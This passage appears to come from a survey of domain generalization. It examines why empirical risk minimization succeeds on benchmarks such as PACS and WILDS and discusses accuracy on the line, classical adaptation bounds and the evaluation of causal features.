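The PACS results fit the theory. With DINOv2, another family of pretrained networks, the gain also shrank as network size increased, from 1.4 points for the small network to 0.2 for the large one. On Amazon reviews, the 1.2-point gain is about equal to the standard deviation of ERM's result.

The 41-point gain on sentiment is surprisingly large. Demographics alone seem unlikely to determine a person's ratings so precisely, and an earlier method that learns a representation of each rater reached only 64.6%. The profile has twelve fields, probably enough to identify many raters individually. If the same people rated both training and test sentences, the classifier could have learned their individual habits, which would not be possible in a new domain. The main text describes the Amazon reviewers as unseen but doesn't describe the sentiment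 raters that way.

IRM, GroupDRO and CORAL did not beat ERM on the sentiment or Amazon data, even though the labelling rule varies in both. This makes sense, because disagreement between raters is a different problem from a spurious feature. If two people interpret the same words differently, the classifier needs to know who is rating, and removing features won't provide that. For invariance methods to have an advantage under posterior drift, there must also be other features whose relation to the label stays the same.

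The theory explains why a description of the domain adds little on PACS. Photographs and sketches hardly overlap as inputs, so a single classifier can almost always be right on both without being told the domain. The theory does not explain why ERM finds a classifier that recognizes sketches after training only on other styles.

### Can the benchmarks reveal reliance on spurious features?

On many benchmarks, networks that are more accurate on data from the training domains are also more accurate on the test domain, a pattern called *accuracy on the line*. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that such benchmarks can't test whether a network relies on spurious features. If relying on them reduced accuracy on the test domain, some networks should be more accurate than others on the training domains but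 less accurate on the test domain.

They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal this reliance, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when the conditions hold. A related abstract, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, states a version of the condition, that the non-causal correlations must reverse in the test data or become much weaker relative to the noise. In the table of four classifiers, test accuracy rises with training accuracy when the new spurious mean is 0.9, but falls steeply when the mean is −3.

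According to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), Salaudeen and colleagues found that many of the datasets they examined from DomainBed and WILDS show accuracy on the line. They call these datasets misspecified for testing robustness to spurious correlations. They also found that spurious correlations are a concern in CivilComments, which is consistent with it being the main exception to ERM's success in WILDS.

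They advise against averaging results across datasets, because an average can hide important differences. DomainBed's overall score combines Colored MNIST, where the correlation between colour and label reverses, with PACS, where a comparable reversal seems unlikely. They also suggest looking for natural events that change correlations, such as a pandemic, instead of relying on changes in image style.

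A shift can be harmful even if a correlation only disappears rather than reverses. Stanford HAI's article describes a model that learned to recognize a collapsed lung from the chest tube that doctors insert after diagnosing it. Undiagnosed patients, for whom a prediction matters most, don't have the tube yet, so a model that relied on it alone would miss every case among them.

However, accuracy on the line can also appear when a benchmark contains a harmful shift, depending on which networks researchers compare. In the two-feature example, suppose two networks give the spurious feature the same weight, but one has a better invariant feature, with mean 1.5 instead of 1. The better network scores 98% instead of 96% in training, and 14% instead of 8% when the spurious mean flips to −3. Training and test accuracy rise together even though the shift is disastrous. Researchers would notice test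 scores this low, but they might miss a smaller drop.

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) makes a similar point about linear classifiers, for which a shift in irrelevant features is not enough to break the pattern. The paper's sufficient conditions for a break also require the classifier to give those features noticeable weight, the shift to push against those weights, and the classifier's margins to be small.

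Averages can also hide a harmful shift within a single test domain. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a search method called OODSelect to find groups of test examples in widely used benchmarks on which higher training-domain accuracy goes with lower test accuracy. These groups sometimes made up more than half of the test set.

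This complicates the claim that the benchmarks are misspecified, because the harmful shifts may be present but masked by other examples on which the same features help. But such a search can find some groups by chance, so the result is convincing only if the pattern holds for networks that the search did not use. The groups are semantically coherent, which is some evidence that they are more than noise.

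### Classical theory and causal features

The older theory of domain adaptation doesn't explain ERM's results well either. Its best-known bound, from Ben-David and colleagues, has roughly this form:

$$\text{test error} \;\le\; \text{training error} + \text{distance between domains} + \lambda.$$

The distance measures how well a classifier from the chosen class can tell the two domains apart. The constant $\lambda$ is the combined error of the best single classifier on both domains. Chen and colleagues point out that the domains in PACS, VLCS and DomainNet don't overlap, so the distance is at its maximum of 1 even for linear classifiers. The bound then allows a test error of 100%.

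Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab (2021), in *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*, tested the theory on a large number of ERM networks and three popular datasets. It didn't give a tight explanation of accuracy on new domains. Three other kinds of measure predicted that accuracy well, although no theory supports them:

- measures related to Fisher information, which describes how sensitive a network's predictions are to small changes in its weights;
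- predictive entropy, which describes how uncertain the predictions are;
- maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the average features of two domains.

The distance between domains probably matters, since maximum mean discrepancy is a measure of distance. But the classical distance is too pessimistic to predict how a particular network will perform, so a worst-case theory can be correct and still predict typical results poorly. This doesn't show whether the shifts that invariance theorems guard against are common.

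Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, tested that question more directly on 16 tabular prediction tasks from areas such as health, employment and education. For each task, they selected the features that plausibly cause the outcome and compared models trained on those features with models trained on all the features. The models trained on all the features were more accurate in new domains on every task, and their accuracy fell no more between domains than that of the models trained on the selected features.

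If the non-causal features had often reversed, the models that used them should have lost at least some of these comparisons. The result suggests that, on tasks like these, discarding a useful feature usually hurts performance more than its instability does. In the two-feature example, discarding the spurious feature also does more harm than keeping it whenever its new mean stays above 0.41.

But the result tests ISR less strongly than it tests the causal ideas behind IRM, because a feature can be invariant without being a cause. A symptom is an effect of a disease, yet it may indicate the disease equally well in every hospital. The linear Gaussian model generates all the features from the label, including the invariant ones. A method that kept the stable effects and discarded the unstable ones could do better than a model that used only causes.

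### Mild benchmarks or a rare worst case?

ERM may succeed because the benchmarks are too mild to need the guarantees, or because the worst case in the theorems is rarer than theorists supposed. For the standard image benchmarks, the evidence better supports the first explanation. The labelling rule is the same in photographs and sketches, the classifiers for different domains point in broadly similar directions, and ERM fails when researchers add a reversal. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* also notes that the creators of NICO++ measured covariate and concept shift in earlier datasets and found that those datasets covered only a narrow range.

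Mild shifts are a less complete explanation for ERM's strength on WILDS and on Nastl and Hardt's tasks, because those data come from practical applications and researchers didn't design the shifts to be easy. ERM's strength there suggests that complete reversals are uncommon in at least some kinds of real data, although both collections cover only a small part of machine learning's uses.

Complete reversals should also be rare when a classifier relies on many spurious features that reverse independently. Suppose it gives equal weight to 100 equally informative spurious features, and each has a 10% chance of reversing in a new environment. About 10 will reverse, with a standard deviation of 3, so the features together keep about 80% of their usual signal. At least 50 would have to reverse to cancel that signal, and the flipped environments in Chen and colleagues' theorem reverse all 100.

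Features don't always change independently, though. Replacing a hospital's scanner may change hundreds of image features at once, and a chest tube alone can mislead a model. The risk is greatest when a classifier relies mainly on one spurious source, as it does in Waterbirds and Colored MNIST, which were both built to have this property.

The choice between average and worst-case performance also matters. *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods* (2022) notes that most theoretical work follows Blanchard and colleagues' early formulation of the problem, while several papers, including the one that introduced IRM, consider the most harmful unseen domain. In the usual version of the early formulation, new domains are drawn at random from the same source as the training domains. A reversal that happens in one new hospital out of a hundred hardly affects average accuracy,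 so ERM may still be the best choice by that measure, even though the result would be unacceptable to that hospital's patients.

Harsher benchmarks wouldn't necessarily favour the methods with guarantees. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) studies classifiers that detect malicious prompts to language models. A classifier built on the language model Llama-3.1-8B scored 8.4 points lower on datasets left out of its training. The researchers tried seven standard remedies, including reweighting and class balancing, with reasonable but not exhaustive tuning. None closed the gap, and the best raised average accuracy by only 0.7 points.

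Projecting out a subspace, the remedy most similar to ISR, reduced accuracy by 1.75 points. The researchers had found that the directions that identify a dataset overlap with those that identify malicious prompts, so removing the dataset directions also removes part of what identifies malicious prompts. The shift was real and harmful, but the features lacked the separate directions that ISR's theorem assumes.
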